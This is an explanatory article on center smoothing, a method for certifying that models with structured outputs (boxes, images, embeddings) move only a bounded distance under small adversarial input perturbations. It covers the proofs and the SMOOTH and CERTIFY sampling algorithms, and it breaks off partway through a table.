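# Center smoothing for certifying model outputs in metric spaces

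## Certificates for models whose outputs are not labels

Center smoothing is a method for making a machine-learning model provably insensitive to small changes in its input. It runs a trained model on many randomly disturbed copies of an input and returns one output from the middle of the results. It also gives a proven limit on how far that output could move if someone altered the input slightly. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) introduced the method for models that produce images, bounding boxes, sets or vectors. Most earlier guarantees of this kind covered classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list.

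### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model fail. In the standard example, a neural network classifies a photograph correctly, but assigns it a different label after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Attackers find such patterns by searching for them. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but are rare in ordinary noise unless the noise is large.

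Researchers often measure the size of a perturbation by its Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white. It can instead change a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on the usual 255-step scale, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter calculated in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

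Adversarial attacks have been studied most in classifiers, but they also work on models with other kinds of output. Kumar and Goldstein list attacks that make a speech recognizer transcribe any phrase the attacker chooses, and attacks on medical image reconstruction that add false structures to a scan or remove a tumor from it. In object detection, where the model draws boxes around the things it finds, a perturbation can shift the boxes or collapse them.

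One response is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for damaging perturbations while the network is still learning and teaches it the right answer on them. This helps, but the search is approximate, so nobody can tell from the result whether a better search would have found a perturbation that still fools the network. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade in which researchers proposed defenses and others broke them with adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defense.

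A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that, for a particular input, no perturbation up to a stated size changes the output by more than a stated tolerance. The guarantee holds however the attacker finds the perturbation, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Brau and colleagues point out that a certified prediction is stable but may still be incorrect. If the model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighborhood. A certificate also covers only the perturbations inside its radius. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels, so the rotated picture usually lies far outside a small ℓ2 radius even though a person would barely notice the difference. For most methods, a missing certificate does not show that the model is unstable, because the method may fail to certify an input where the model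 is stable.

### From an unchanged label to a bounded distance

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that every input within a given distance of x gets the same label as x. A classifier can satisfy this because it has few possible outputs and assigns the same one to whole regions of inputs.

The same demand makes no sense for a model that sharpens photographs. If the input photograph gets slightly darker, the output ought to get slightly darker too, and a model whose output never changed would be ignoring its input. An embedding model, which turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists, has the same property. Some movement is unavoidable, so the useful question is how much. Kumar and Goldstein put the certified statement this way:

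for all x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε1, d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ ε2.

Here f̄ is the smoothed function, a stabilized version of the original model f (the base function), and d is a distance between outputs. The user picks the input radius ε1, the largest perturbation the certificate should cover, and the procedure computes the certified output radius ε2 for each input. A small ε2 means that no perturbation of size up to ε1 can move the output far. This guarantee holds with high probability, 99% in Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, because the procedure relies on random samples.

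In related work, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) proves a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a clean input and a perturbed one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

Everything now depends on d. A metric is a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of objects, in such a way that the distance is zero only between an object and itself and is the same in both directions. Straight-line distance between towns is the familiar case. A metric must also obey the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c): a detour through a third town never makes the trip shorter. (Center smoothing can make do with somewhat less than a full metric.)

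The objects can also be boxes, such as two drawn around the same pedestrian. A common distance between them is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the area they share to the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 square pixels each share 80, they cover 120 in total, so their distance is 1 − 80/120, or one third. Identical boxes have distance 0, and boxes that do not overlap have distance 1.

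A metric lets us define balls. The ball of radius r around a point z contains every point within distance r of z. In a space of boxes, a ball is a collection of boxes that all overlap heavily with a central one. Such a ball isn't round, but the proofs don't rely on roundness.

### Randomized smoothing and the Gaussian bound

Center smoothing takes its guarantee from randomized smoothing, which was first developed for classifiers. Given a classifier f and an input x, randomized smoothing runs f on many copies of x, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the noise level, added to every coordinate. The smoothed classifier returns the label that comes up most often. Two earlier groups had already proved guarantees for this operation when Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest one possible without further knowledge of f in 2019.

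It rests on one inequality. Let S be any set of outputs; for a classifier, S might contain just the label "cat". Suppose that f(x + noise) lands in S with probability p. Now shift the input to some x′ at distance at most ε from x. Then

P[f(x′ + noise) ∈ S] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(t) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.841. The inverse Φ⁻¹ maps a probability to the matching t, called a quantile. More generally, the q-quantile of a collection of numbers is the value that a fraction q of them do not exceed. If a commute takes at most 40 minutes on nine mornings out of ten, then 40 minutes is its 0.9-quantile.

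If p = 0.99 and the shift is as large as the noise level (ε = σ), the calculation starts from the 0.99-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is about 2.326. Subtracting ε/σ = 1 leaves 1.326, and Φ(1.326) is about 0.908. An outcome that occurred 99% of the time around x therefore occurs at least about 90.8% of the time around x′, whichever direction the attacker chose. The guarantee drops to about 0.628 at ε = 2σ and to one half at about ε = 2.326σ.

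The formula includes no details of the network because the guarantee comes entirely from the noise. The noisy copies of x form a cloud in input space, and the noisy copies of x′ form a second cloud of the same shape, slightly displaced, so the two largely overlap. Any network divides the input space into points that it sends into S and points that it sends elsewhere. The first cloud puts probability p on the points sent into S, and the remaining question is how little probability the second cloud could put on them.

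One can answer that by finding the worst division of the space, whether or not any real network produces it. In that division, the region with probability p under the first cloud contains the points most likely under that cloud relative to the second. These points lie on the side away from x′, so the boundary is a flat cut perpendicular to the shift. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two probability distributions apart.

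With a flat cut, only the coordinate along the shift matters. The cut is at σΦ⁻¹(p) measured from x, and at σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε measured from x′, which lies ε further along. Dividing the second value by σ and applying Φ gives the bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). A real network does at least as well as the flat cut, however complicated its boundaries. The bound therefore depends only on p, the noise level and the size of the shift, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) spells out.

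A classifier with two labels keeps its prediction as long as the winning label's probability stays above one half. The bound guarantees this for every ε below σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 1.16.

The bound is tight if p is all that one knows about the classifier. No larger radius is provable, because the classifier could be the one with a flat decision boundary. A classifier may still be far more stable than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct one whose smoothed label is the same everywhere but whose certified radius is as close to zero as one likes.

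The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 size of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. A network trained only on clean images performs poorly on such inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. The noise still reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, they certified correct labels for 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and for 12% at radius 3.0. The larger radius required raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

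Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so one estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies of the input and counting, then replaces the estimate with a lower limit that is very probably below the true value. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, because with a small probability that the user sets in advance, an unlucky sample leads to a certificate that is too generous. The randomness comes from the sampling, not from the attacker's choice of perturbation.

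### The present standing of randomized smoothing

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls randomized smoothing the state of the art in robustness certification because it works on large networks and requires no knowledge of their architecture. Figures from 2026 fit that description. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that smoothing certified correct labels for 56.08% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14, compared with 41.2% for the best deterministic method in their comparison. That method, from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), uses a two-billion-parameter network with a limit on its sensitivity built into its layers, so its certificate holds with certainty. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, though the difference in size hardly favors smoothing, which used a much smaller network, a ResNet-50.

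Smoothing takes more computing time than the deterministic method. The smoothing result required 2,000 runs of the network per image instead of one. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs per image, which took 110 seconds. At that rate, the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take about 1,500 hours. Reducing this computing time has become a separate line of research. *RRISE* (2026), for instance, trains a second network to estimate the certified radius in one pass.

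Brau and colleagues regard the computation the method requires and its merely probabilistic guarantee as serious obstacles to using it at all. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* judges that no existing defense satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both images and text. So "state of the art" here means the best available certificate for a large network, which may not be good enough to deploy.

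### Outputs that cannot win a vote

A smoothed classifier returns the label predicted most often across noisy copies of the input. This doesn't work when the outputs are images or embeddings, because practically every noisy copy produces a slightly different output, so no output is the most common.

The obvious substitute is the average, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses it for models that predict a single number. But some outputs have no natural average, such as three sentences, or a set of four boxes and a set of five. Averages are also sensitive to outliers. If the outputs have no upper limit, one extreme output among thousands can shift the average by any amount.

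Kumar and Goldstein apply the Gaussian bound to balls in output space instead of to labels. They can do this because the bound holds for any set S, and whether an output lands in a ball is a yes-or-no question, just like whether the label is "cat". If 99% of the noisy outputs around x lie within distance R of some point, then at least 90.8% still lie within R of that point after x shifts by a distance of σ. The smoothed function returns the center of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs, so an outlier outside that ball can be arbitrarily far away without moving the center.

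## The smoothed output and the proof that it cannot move far

The smoothed output f̄(x) is the center of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs on noisy copies of x. Each such output is f(x + δ), where δ is the Gaussian noise, and the ball's radius is r*(x). If several balls tie for smallest, Kumar and Goldstein let f̄(x) be the center of any of them.

This definition is idealized because it uses exact probabilities. The version that uses samples follows the same argument but gives a larger bound.

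On a number line, a ball is an interval, so f̄(x) is the midpoint of the shortest interval that holds at least half the outputs. Suppose the noisy copies of x produce the values 0, 3, 4, 9 and 13 with equal probability. An interval must contain at least three of these values to hold at least half the probability. The shortest such interval runs from 0 to 4, so f̄(x) = 2, which is not one of the outputs. By comparison, the median is 4 and the mean is 5.8.

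### Why outliers cannot drag the center away

If the output 13 changes to 13,000, the mean rises to about 2,603, but the center stays at 2 because the interval from 0 to 4 still holds three of the five values.

The same protection exists in any metric space. Suppose that more than half of the outputs lie within a distance ρ of some point a. The smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs then has a radius of at most ρ, because the ball of radius ρ around a holds that many. The two balls must overlap, since otherwise they would together hold more than 100% of the outputs. The center of the smallest ball is therefore at most 2ρ from a, wherever the other outputs are.

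Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, which *Transformed Fréchet Means for Robust Estimation in Hadamard Spaces* (2025) defines as the fraction of a distribution that an adversary must corrupt to make a statistic diverge. The mean's breakdown point is zero, and the center's is one half. An adversary who controls half of the outputs can move the center arbitrarily far by placing them all at one distant point, where a ball of radius zero then contains the required half.

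A minority can still move the center a little. If the output 9 in the example changes to 5, the shortest interval runs from 3 to 5 and the center moves from 2 to 4.

### The theorem

Let B(z, r) be the ball of radius r around z. Theorem 1 of Kumar and Goldstein starts from a radius R that satisfies the following condition:

for all x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε1, P[f(x′ + δ) ∈ B(f̄(x), R)] > 1/2.

In words, the ball of radius R around the clean center still holds a majority of the outputs after any allowed perturbation. The theorem concludes that, for all these x′,

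d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ 2R.

The condition covers infinitely many perturbed inputs, but the Gaussian bound makes it possible to find an R that satisfies it by running the model only on noisy copies of x. If the ball holds a share p of the outputs around x, it holds at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − h) of the outputs around x′, where h = ε1/σ. This lower bound exceeds one half whenever p is greater than Φ(h), so the condition holds for any R such that more than Φ(h) of the outputs around x lie within R of the center. Φ(h) is 84.1% for h = 1 and 97.7% for h = 2.

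For example, a model might locate the left pupil in a photograph, with distances measured in pixels. If the noise level and the input radius are both 0.5, then h = 1. If 85% of the noisy outputs lie within 3 pixels of the center, then after any perturbation of size up to 0.5, at least Φ(1.036 − 1), or about 51.5%, of the outputs still lie within 3 pixels of the original center. By the theorem, the smoothed location moves by at most 6 pixels.

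### The proof

For a perturbed input x′, the ball of radius R around the old center f̄(x) holds more than half of the outputs around x′, by the condition on R. The ball of radius r*(x′) around the new center f̄(x′) holds at least half of them, by the definition of f̄. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two balls must have a point y in common.

Since y is in both balls, it lies within R of the old center and within r*(x′) of the new one. The triangle inequality turns this into a bound on the distance between the centers:

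d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ d(f̄(x), y) + d(y, f̄(x′)) ≤ R + r*(x′).

The user doesn't know r*(x′), which depends on the attacker's choice of x′. But the ball of radius R around the old center holds more than half of the outputs around x′, so it is one of the balls that compete to be the smallest there. The winner cannot be larger, so r*(x′) ≤ R, and the distance is at most 2R. (The proof in a preprint by Kumar and Goldstein refers at this last step to the outputs around x, where the argument needs those around x′. The theorem is unaffected.)

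Replacing r*(x′) by R can loosen the bound considerably. In the pupil example, if half of the outputs around x′ lay within 1 pixel of some point, the smoothed output could move at most 3 + 1 = 4 pixels. The certificate would still be 6 pixels, because it has to hold for every x′.

### What the proof requires of the distance and the ball

Using a share of one half in f̄ minimizes the share of outputs around x′ that the ball around the old center must contain. If f̄ used the smallest ball with 40% of the outputs, the old ball would need more than 60% of the outputs around x′ to guarantee an overlap. If f̄ used 60%, a smaller share would guarantee an overlap, but the old ball would still need 60% to guarantee that r*(x′) does not exceed R. Either change requires a larger share around x′, and therefore a share even closer to 100% around x.

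The proof uses symmetry at the shared point y. A ball contains the points within a given distance of its center, measured from the center, so the overlap bounds d(f̄(x′), y). The triangle inequality uses d(y, f̄(x′)), which symmetry makes equal to d(f̄(x′), y).

The theorem's bound can fail if the distance violates the triangle inequality, as squared distance on a number line does. The squared distance is 1 from 0 to 1 and 1 from 1 to 2, but 4 from 0 to 2. Balls of radius 1 centered at 0 and 2 therefore share the point 1, yet their centers are 4 apart, which is twice the bound.

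The proof never adds or averages outputs, so they need not be vectors. It also doesn't use the number of output dimensions or the rule that different objects are a positive distance apart.

### Class labels as a special case

A short calculation shows that the theorem gives the known result for classifiers, as a proper extension of randomized smoothing should. Let the distance between two labels be 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. A ball with a radius below 1 then contains a single label, and a ball of radius 1 contains all of them.

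Suppose that f returns "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The ball of radius 0 around "cat" holds enough probability, and no other label does, so the center is "cat", the majority label. The certificate is zero if R = 0 satisfies the condition, which requires the probability of "cat" to stay above one half at every allowed x′. The Gaussian bound guarantees this exactly when

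ε1 < σΦ⁻¹(p).

A certificate of zero means the label cannot change. The threshold is the certified radius that Cohen and colleagues proved for two classes, including the strict inequality. For any larger ε1, the smallest usable R is 1 and the certificate is 2, which is useless because no two labels are more than 1 apart.

With more than two labels, center smoothing loses some of the advantages of a smoothed classifier. If no label's probability reaches one half, the smallest ball has radius 1 and every label is a valid center, whereas a smoothed classifier still returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues also prove a larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), when the runner-up's probability q is known. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, this gives 0.77σ, compared with 0.25σ from the majority alone. Their algorithm doesn't use this larger radius because it sets q to 1 − p, which reduces the radius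 to σΦ⁻¹(p).

### Why the factor cannot be smaller than 2

An example with three output values shows that the condition on R does not guarantee a smaller bound. Suppose the outputs are numbers, the old center is 0, and the outputs around x′ are −R with probability 0.49, R with probability 0.02, and 3R with probability 0.49.

The interval from −R to R holds 51% of the outputs, so the condition holds at x′. The interval from R to 3R also holds 51%. Any shorter interval contains at most one of the three values, and therefore at most 49% of the outputs. The balls of radius R around 0 and 2R tie for smallest, so the definition allows f̄(x′) = 2R, which moves the center by the full 2R.

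The tie isn't essential. If we lower the value 3R slightly, say to 2.9R, the right-hand interval is strictly the shortest and the new center is 1.95R.

One might still suspect that Gaussian noise rules out such a jump, because the outputs around x and x′ come from the same function and their distributions cannot differ arbitrarily. It doesn't rule it out when the perturbation is three times the noise level. Take a function of a single number t, with σ = 1, a clean input of 0 and a perturbed input of 3:

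| Input t | Output f(t) | Share of outputs around 0 | Share of outputs around 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| above 0, up to 1 | R | 34.1% | 2.1% |
| above 1, up to 3.03 | −R | 15.7% | 48.9% |
| above 3.03 | 2.9R | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Half of the outputs around the clean input are exactly 0, so the center is 0. The interval from −R to R contains 99.878% of them, just above the required Φ(3) = 99.865%, so the certificate is 2R. Around the perturbed input, the shortest interval containing at least half of the outputs runs from R to 2.9R, so the center moves by 1.95R. Replacing 2.9 with a number closer to 3 brings the movement arbitrarily close to 2R. A better general bound would have to use more information about the outputs than the share inside one ball.

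### Where the argument came from

The geometric part of the proof is much older than center smoothing. Hsu and Sabato (2013), in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, used it to estimate quantities from data with occasional extreme values. They split the data into groups and compute one estimate from each. Most of these estimates are good, but a few may be far off. For each estimate, they find the smallest ball around it that contains more than half of the estimates, and keep the estimate whose ball is smallest. If more than half of the estimates lie within ε of the truth, the chosen one lies within 3ε of it. The factor falls to 2 if the method may choose any point in the space.

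Their proof also uses two overlapping majorities and the triangle inequality. If the old center replaces the truth and the outputs around x′ replace the estimates, the version with factor 2 becomes the geometric step of Theorem 1. Hsu and Sabato show that both factors are the best possible and trace the technique to a 1983 textbook by Nemirovsky and Yudin. Kumar and Goldstein added the link to adversarial perturbations, using the Gaussian bound to guarantee that a majority of outputs stays near the old center under every perturbation up to ε1.

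Kumar and Goldstein, both at the University of Maryland, released the first version of their paper in February 2021. It covered vector-valued functions, such as a network that marks the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth in a photograph of a face, and used Euclidean distance between outputs. They mentioned only in the conclusion that the procedure could work for general metrics.

That version also included a calculation that helps explain what determines R. Suppose f projects its input onto an r-dimensional subspace. The projection removes the noise in all other directions, so the outputs form an r-dimensional Gaussian cloud with a radius of about σ√r, however many coordinates the input has. With σ = 0.5 and r = 100, most outputs lie about 5 from the center.

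Later versions of the paper focused mainly on general metric spaces. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference, with the subtitle *Certified Robustness for Networks with Structured Outputs*. Kumar's dissertation, *Extending the Scope of Provable Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, presents the method alongside certificates for other settings that standard guarantees don't cover, including reinforcement learning, where an attacker can adapt to an agent's earlier actions, and models that process a continuous stream of data.

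## Computing the center and the bound from samples

Theorem 1 uses the exact center and exact probabilities, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Kumar and Goldstein therefore work from random samples, using two algorithms. SMOOTH takes an input x and returns an approximate center f̂(x), which serves as the smoothed model's output. CERTIFY takes x and returns the certified output radius ε2. Someone who wants only the output runs SMOOTH alone.

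### How SMOOTH picks a center

SMOOTH needs a noise level σ, a sample size n, a slack Δ and a permitted failure probability α1. It works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to x n times, independently, and run f on each noisy copy.
2. For each of the n outputs, compute the distances to all n outputs, itself included, and take their median. The output with the smallest median is the sample-point center z. Its median distance r is the radius of a ball around z that holds at least half of the sample.
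3. Run f on n new noisy copies of x, and count the share ρ of the new outputs that fall inside this ball.
4. Compute two margins, Δ1 = √(ln(2/α1)/2n) and Δ2 = ½ − ρ + Δ1.
5. If either margin is larger than Δ, discard z and abstain. Otherwise return z.

For the five outputs 0, 3, 4, 9 and 13 from the earlier example, the median distances are 4, 3, 4, 5 and 9. SMOOTH would pick 3, whose ball of radius 3 runs from 0 to 6. The exact center is 2, with a radius of 2.

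SMOOTH checks the ball on a second batch of outputs because it chose the ball to fit the first. Half of the first batch always falls inside, even if the ball fits that batch only by luck. The second batch had no influence on the choice, so the share ρ of its outputs inside the ball is an unbiased estimate of how much of the whole output distribution the ball contains.

The margin Δ1 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In n independent draws, the observed share exceeds the true share by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²), and the same limit applies to falling short by more than t. Setting t = Δ1 makes this limit α1/2. SMOOTH uses the inequality twice, once per batch, so the total probability of failure is at most α1.

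In most of their experiments, Kumar and Goldstein use n = 10,000, Δ = 0.05 and α1 = 0.005. Then Δ1 is about 0.017, and SMOOTH abstains if fewer than about 46.7% of the new outputs fall inside the ball. A smaller sample raises this threshold, to 48.9% for n = 2,000, because the estimate ρ is less certain. Below about 1,200 samples, Δ1 exceeds 0.05, so SMOOTH always abstains.

A larger Δ makes abstention rarer but weakens the certificate, so Kumar and Goldstein set it as low as they can without abstaining too often. For one experiment, on a model that generates images, they report Δ = 0.8. This must be a misprint, probably for 0.08, since the proof requires a ball that contains a fraction ½ + Δ of the outputs, and that fraction can't exceed 1. The experiment used n = 2,000, and with Δ = 0.05 the procedure would have abstained in roughly a quarter of the runs.

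### Why the sample-point center costs a factor of 2

The sample-point center is always one of the sampled outputs, so its ball can have up to twice the radius of the best ball, which may be centered elsewhere.

Let c be the center of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the sample, and let r₀ be its radius. Take any sampled output a inside this ball. For every other sampled output b inside it, the triangle inequality gives

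d(a, b) ≤ d(a, c) + d(c, b) ≤ 2r₀.

A ball of radius 2r₀ around a therefore contains every sampled output in the best ball, which is at least half of the sample. So the median distance from a is at most 2r₀. The sample-point center has the smallest median distance of all sampled outputs, so its radius is also at most 2r₀. In Kumar and Goldstein's notation, the approximation factor β is 2.

Some samples reach this factor. In an example from Hsu and Sabato, applied here to ten outputs on the number line, four outputs are at 0, two at 2 and four at 4. A ball of radius 1 around the point 1 holds six of them. But no output lies at 1, and a ball centered at 0, 2 or 4 needs a radius of 2 to hold at least five. All three positions tie, so the rule may return 4, which is three units from 1.

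The rule has compensating advantages. It needs only the distances between outputs, and it always returns something that the model actually produced.

### Older uses of the same rule

Hsu and Sabato used the rule in step 2 to choose among estimates from separate groups of data. They present it as a generalization of the median-of-means estimator, which averages each group and returns the median of the averages. Points in a general metric space have no order from which to take a median, so the rule picks the point with the smallest median distance to the others.

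Suppose each group's estimate independently has a probability of at least 2/3 of lying within a distance ε of the truth. Hsu and Sabato calculate that with k groups, the chosen estimate then lies within 3ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − exp(−k/18), so 83 groups are enough for 99%. They also extend the rule to uncertain distances. If most of the measured distances are correct to within a factor of 2, the guarantee weakens from 3ε to 9ε.

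Private data analysis uses a closely related center, called the center of attention, when an analyst wants to publish a statistic without revealing whether any particular person's record is in the database. The analyst computes the statistic on many small random parts of the database, so that one person's record can affect only a few of the results. For each result, the analyst then finds the smallest ball centered on it that contains slightly more than half of all results. The center of attention is the result whose ball is smallest.

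If one record changes, the old ball and the new ball each still hold a majority of the unaffected results, so they overlap. This limits how far the center can move, and the analyst adds enough random noise to hide a movement of that size. The surplus above one half serves much the same purpose as Δ in SMOOTH. The threat is different because changing one record can completely replace a few results, whereas an adversarial perturbation can slightly change every noisy output.

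### Why SMOOTH does not compute the exact center

Finding the smallest ball that holds half of a sample is a known problem in computational geometry, called the "smallest k-enclosing ball" or "1-center with outliers" problem. Center smoothing takes its name from the second term. Kumar and Goldstein note that the problem is NP-complete for a general metric. Shenmaier (2013), in *The smallest k-enclosing ball problem*, proved that it is NP-hard even for Euclidean distance if the number of dimensions is not fixed in advance. In a fixed number of dimensions, it can be solved in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing.

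*A branch-and-bound algorithm for the minimum radius k-enclosing ball problem* (Cavaleiro and Alizadeh, 2017) describes the proof as a reduction from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k members who are all connected to each other. A simple construction shows how the two problems are related for a group of people who all have the same number of friends. It represents each person by a point with one coordinate per friendship, equal to 1 if the person belongs to that friendship and 0 otherwise. Two friends share a 1, so their points lie slightly closer together than those of two strangers. If k people are all friends with each other, their points fit into a smaller ball than those of any k people who aren't. Finding the smallest ball that contains k points would therefore show whether such a group exists.

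Cavaleiro and Alizadeh give an exact method for Euclidean distance. It builds subsets one point at a time and drops a subset as soon as its enclosing ball is at least as large as the best solution so far, because adding points never shrinks the ball. This avoids most of the search, but the number of subsets grows very quickly with the sample size. A sample of 30 points has about 155 million subsets of 15, and SMOOTH usually draws 10,000 points.

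Approximations better than a factor of 2 exist for Euclidean distance. Shenmaier gives a method that finds a ball with a radius at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, in time proportional to n^(1/ε² + 1) times the number of dimensions. At ε = 1, the method matches the sample-point center, with a factor of 2 in quadratic time. At ε = 0.5, the time grows as n⁵, which is 10²⁰ for n = 10,000.

Kumar and Goldstein point instead to *Approximate Clustering via Core-Sets* by Bădoiu, Har-Peled and Indyk (2002). A core-set is a small subset of points whose smallest enclosing ball approximates that of the full set. The algorithm starts with two distant points and computes their smallest enclosing ball. While some point lies well outside the ball, it adds that point and recomputes the ball. Each addition increases the radius by a factor of at least 1 + ε²/16, and the radius cannot exceed that of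 the smallest ball around all the points, so the process soon stops. The size of the core-set depends on ε but not on the number of points or dimensions. This version encloses all the points, but the paper also describes one that can leave out outliers, as center smoothing requires.

With β = 1.1, the final bound would be 2.1R̂ instead of 3R̂, but Kumar and Goldstein use the factor-2 rule in their experiments. They also mention that trying every candidate gives the exact answer in some cases, such as when a model has only a few possible outputs. In those cases, β is 1 and the bound is 2R̂.

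### Smooth-HD for large outputs

Finding the sample-point center requires computing the distance between every pair of outputs, about 50 million pairs for n = 10,000. SMOOTH must also keep all the outputs in memory until it has compared them. Ten thousand color images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels take up about 126 gigabytes at four bytes per value.

A method that doesn't use randomness can skip some of the comparisons, but its guarantee is looser. Narayanan (2018), in *Deterministic O(1)-Approximation Algorithms to 1-Center Clustering with Outliers*, gives such a method for arbitrary metrics. For any whole number C, it takes time proportional to n^(1 + 1/C) and returns a ball with a radius up to 2C times the smallest possible. With C = 2, the time grows with n^1.5 instead of n², but β rises to 4 and the certificate to 5R̂.

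Random choice avoids this penalty. As Narayanan notes, a randomly selected point is a good enough center with constant probability, and checking it takes only one pass through the data. Kumar and Goldstein use the same idea in Smooth-HD, a version of SMOOTH for high-dimensional outputs. Smooth-HD first draws about 30 outputs as candidate centers. It then draws n more in batches, recording their distances to the candidates and deleting each batch before drawing the next. It chooses the candidate with the smallest median distance as the center and checks it on a fresh sample, as before.

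With 30 candidates and n = 10,000, this takes 300,000 distance computations, and only the candidates and one batch have to be in memory at a time. For the generated images of 128 by 128 pixels, a batch contained 150 outputs.

The factor of 2 holds if at least one candidate lies in the smallest ball that contains a share ½ + Δ1 of the output distribution. Each candidate has a better than even chance of landing there, so the probability that all 30 miss is below 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Kumar and Goldstein leave this out of the stated failure probability, but it is negligible compared with α1 = 0.005. With only five candidates, it could be as high as 3%, which would be too large to ignore.

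### From the sampled center to a bound of 3R̂

The proof of the sampled guarantee follows that of Theorem 1, with Δ added on one side and subtracted on the other. Let r̂(x′) be the radius of the smallest ball, centered anywhere, that contains at least a fraction ½ + Δ of the outputs around a perturbed input x′. If SMOOTH runs on x′ and returns a point z′, two statements about z′ hold, each failing with probability at most α1/2.

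First, the ball SMOOTH found around z′ has a radius of at most 2r̂(x′). The ball that defines r̂(x′) contains at least ½ + Δ of the distribution, and Δ ≥ Δ1, so by Hoeffding's inequality it contains at least half of the first batch. The smallest ball containing at least half of that batch therefore has a radius of at most r̂(x′), and requiring the center to be a sample point at most doubles the radius.

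Second, this ball holds at least ½ − Δ of the outputs around x′. The true share is at least ρ − Δ1, which equals ½ − Δ2, and SMOOTH would have abstained if Δ2 were larger than Δ.

CERTIFY supplies the other half of the argument. It finds a radius R̂ such that the ball around the clean output f̂(x) holds more than ½ + Δ of the outputs around every allowed x′. This share and the ½ − Δ around z′ add up to more than 1, so the balls overlap and, as in Theorem 1, their centers are at most R̂ + 2r̂(x′) apart. Also as before, r̂(x′) cannot exceed R̂, because the ball around f̂(x) already holds the required share. Hence

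d(f̂(x), f̂(x′)) ≤ 3R̂.

Theorem 3 of Kumar and Goldstein gives the bound (1 + β)R̂ for a general approximation factor β. Their Theorem 2 covers the case β = 1, in which SMOOTH finds the best ball for its sample and the bound is 2R̂.

The number-line example from Hsu and Sabato shows that this argument cannot give a bound below 3R̂. Let the clean output and R̂ both be 1. If 40% of the outputs around x′ are at 0, 20% at 2 and 40% at 4, the ball around 1 still holds 60% of them, but SMOOTH may return 4, which is 3R̂ from the clean output.

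The factor β affects only the ball around the perturbed output. At the clean input, CERTIFY measures distances from whatever point SMOOTH returned, so the proof holds even if that point is a poor center, though R̂ will be larger.

### How CERTIFY finds the radius

CERTIFY takes the settings of SMOOTH, the input radius ε1, a second sample size m and a second failure probability α2.

1. Run SMOOTH on x to get f̂(x).
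2. Run f on m new noisy copies of x, and compute the distance from each output to f̂(x).
3. Set p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε1/σ).
4. Set q = p + √(ln(1/α2)/2m).
5. Take R̂ to be the q-quantile of the m distances.
6. Return ε2 = (1 + β)R̂.

The third step uses the Gaussian bound of Cohen and colleagues as Theorem 1 does, but with ½ + Δ instead of ½. Here, p is the share around x that guarantees a share of ½ + Δ around every x′.

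The fourth step allows for sampling error. The share of sampled distances below R̂ may be higher than the true share, so CERTIFY uses a slightly larger target share than the guarantee requires. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the size of this margin. It limits the error for all radii at once, so Kumar and Goldstein can choose R̂ from the same sample of distances that they use to measure the shares. Hoeffding's inequality would require them to choose the ball before sampling.

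The usual settings are α2 = 0.005 and m = 1,000,000, which give a margin of about 0.0016. For the face detector, Kumar and Goldstein use m = 10,000, for a margin of 0.016. The table shows the resulting shares for Δ = 0.05 and several values of h = ε1/σ. The second column is the share Theorem 1 would require if the exact center and probabilities were known.

| h | Exact requirement, Φ(h) | p | q for m = 1,000,000 | q for m = 10,000 |
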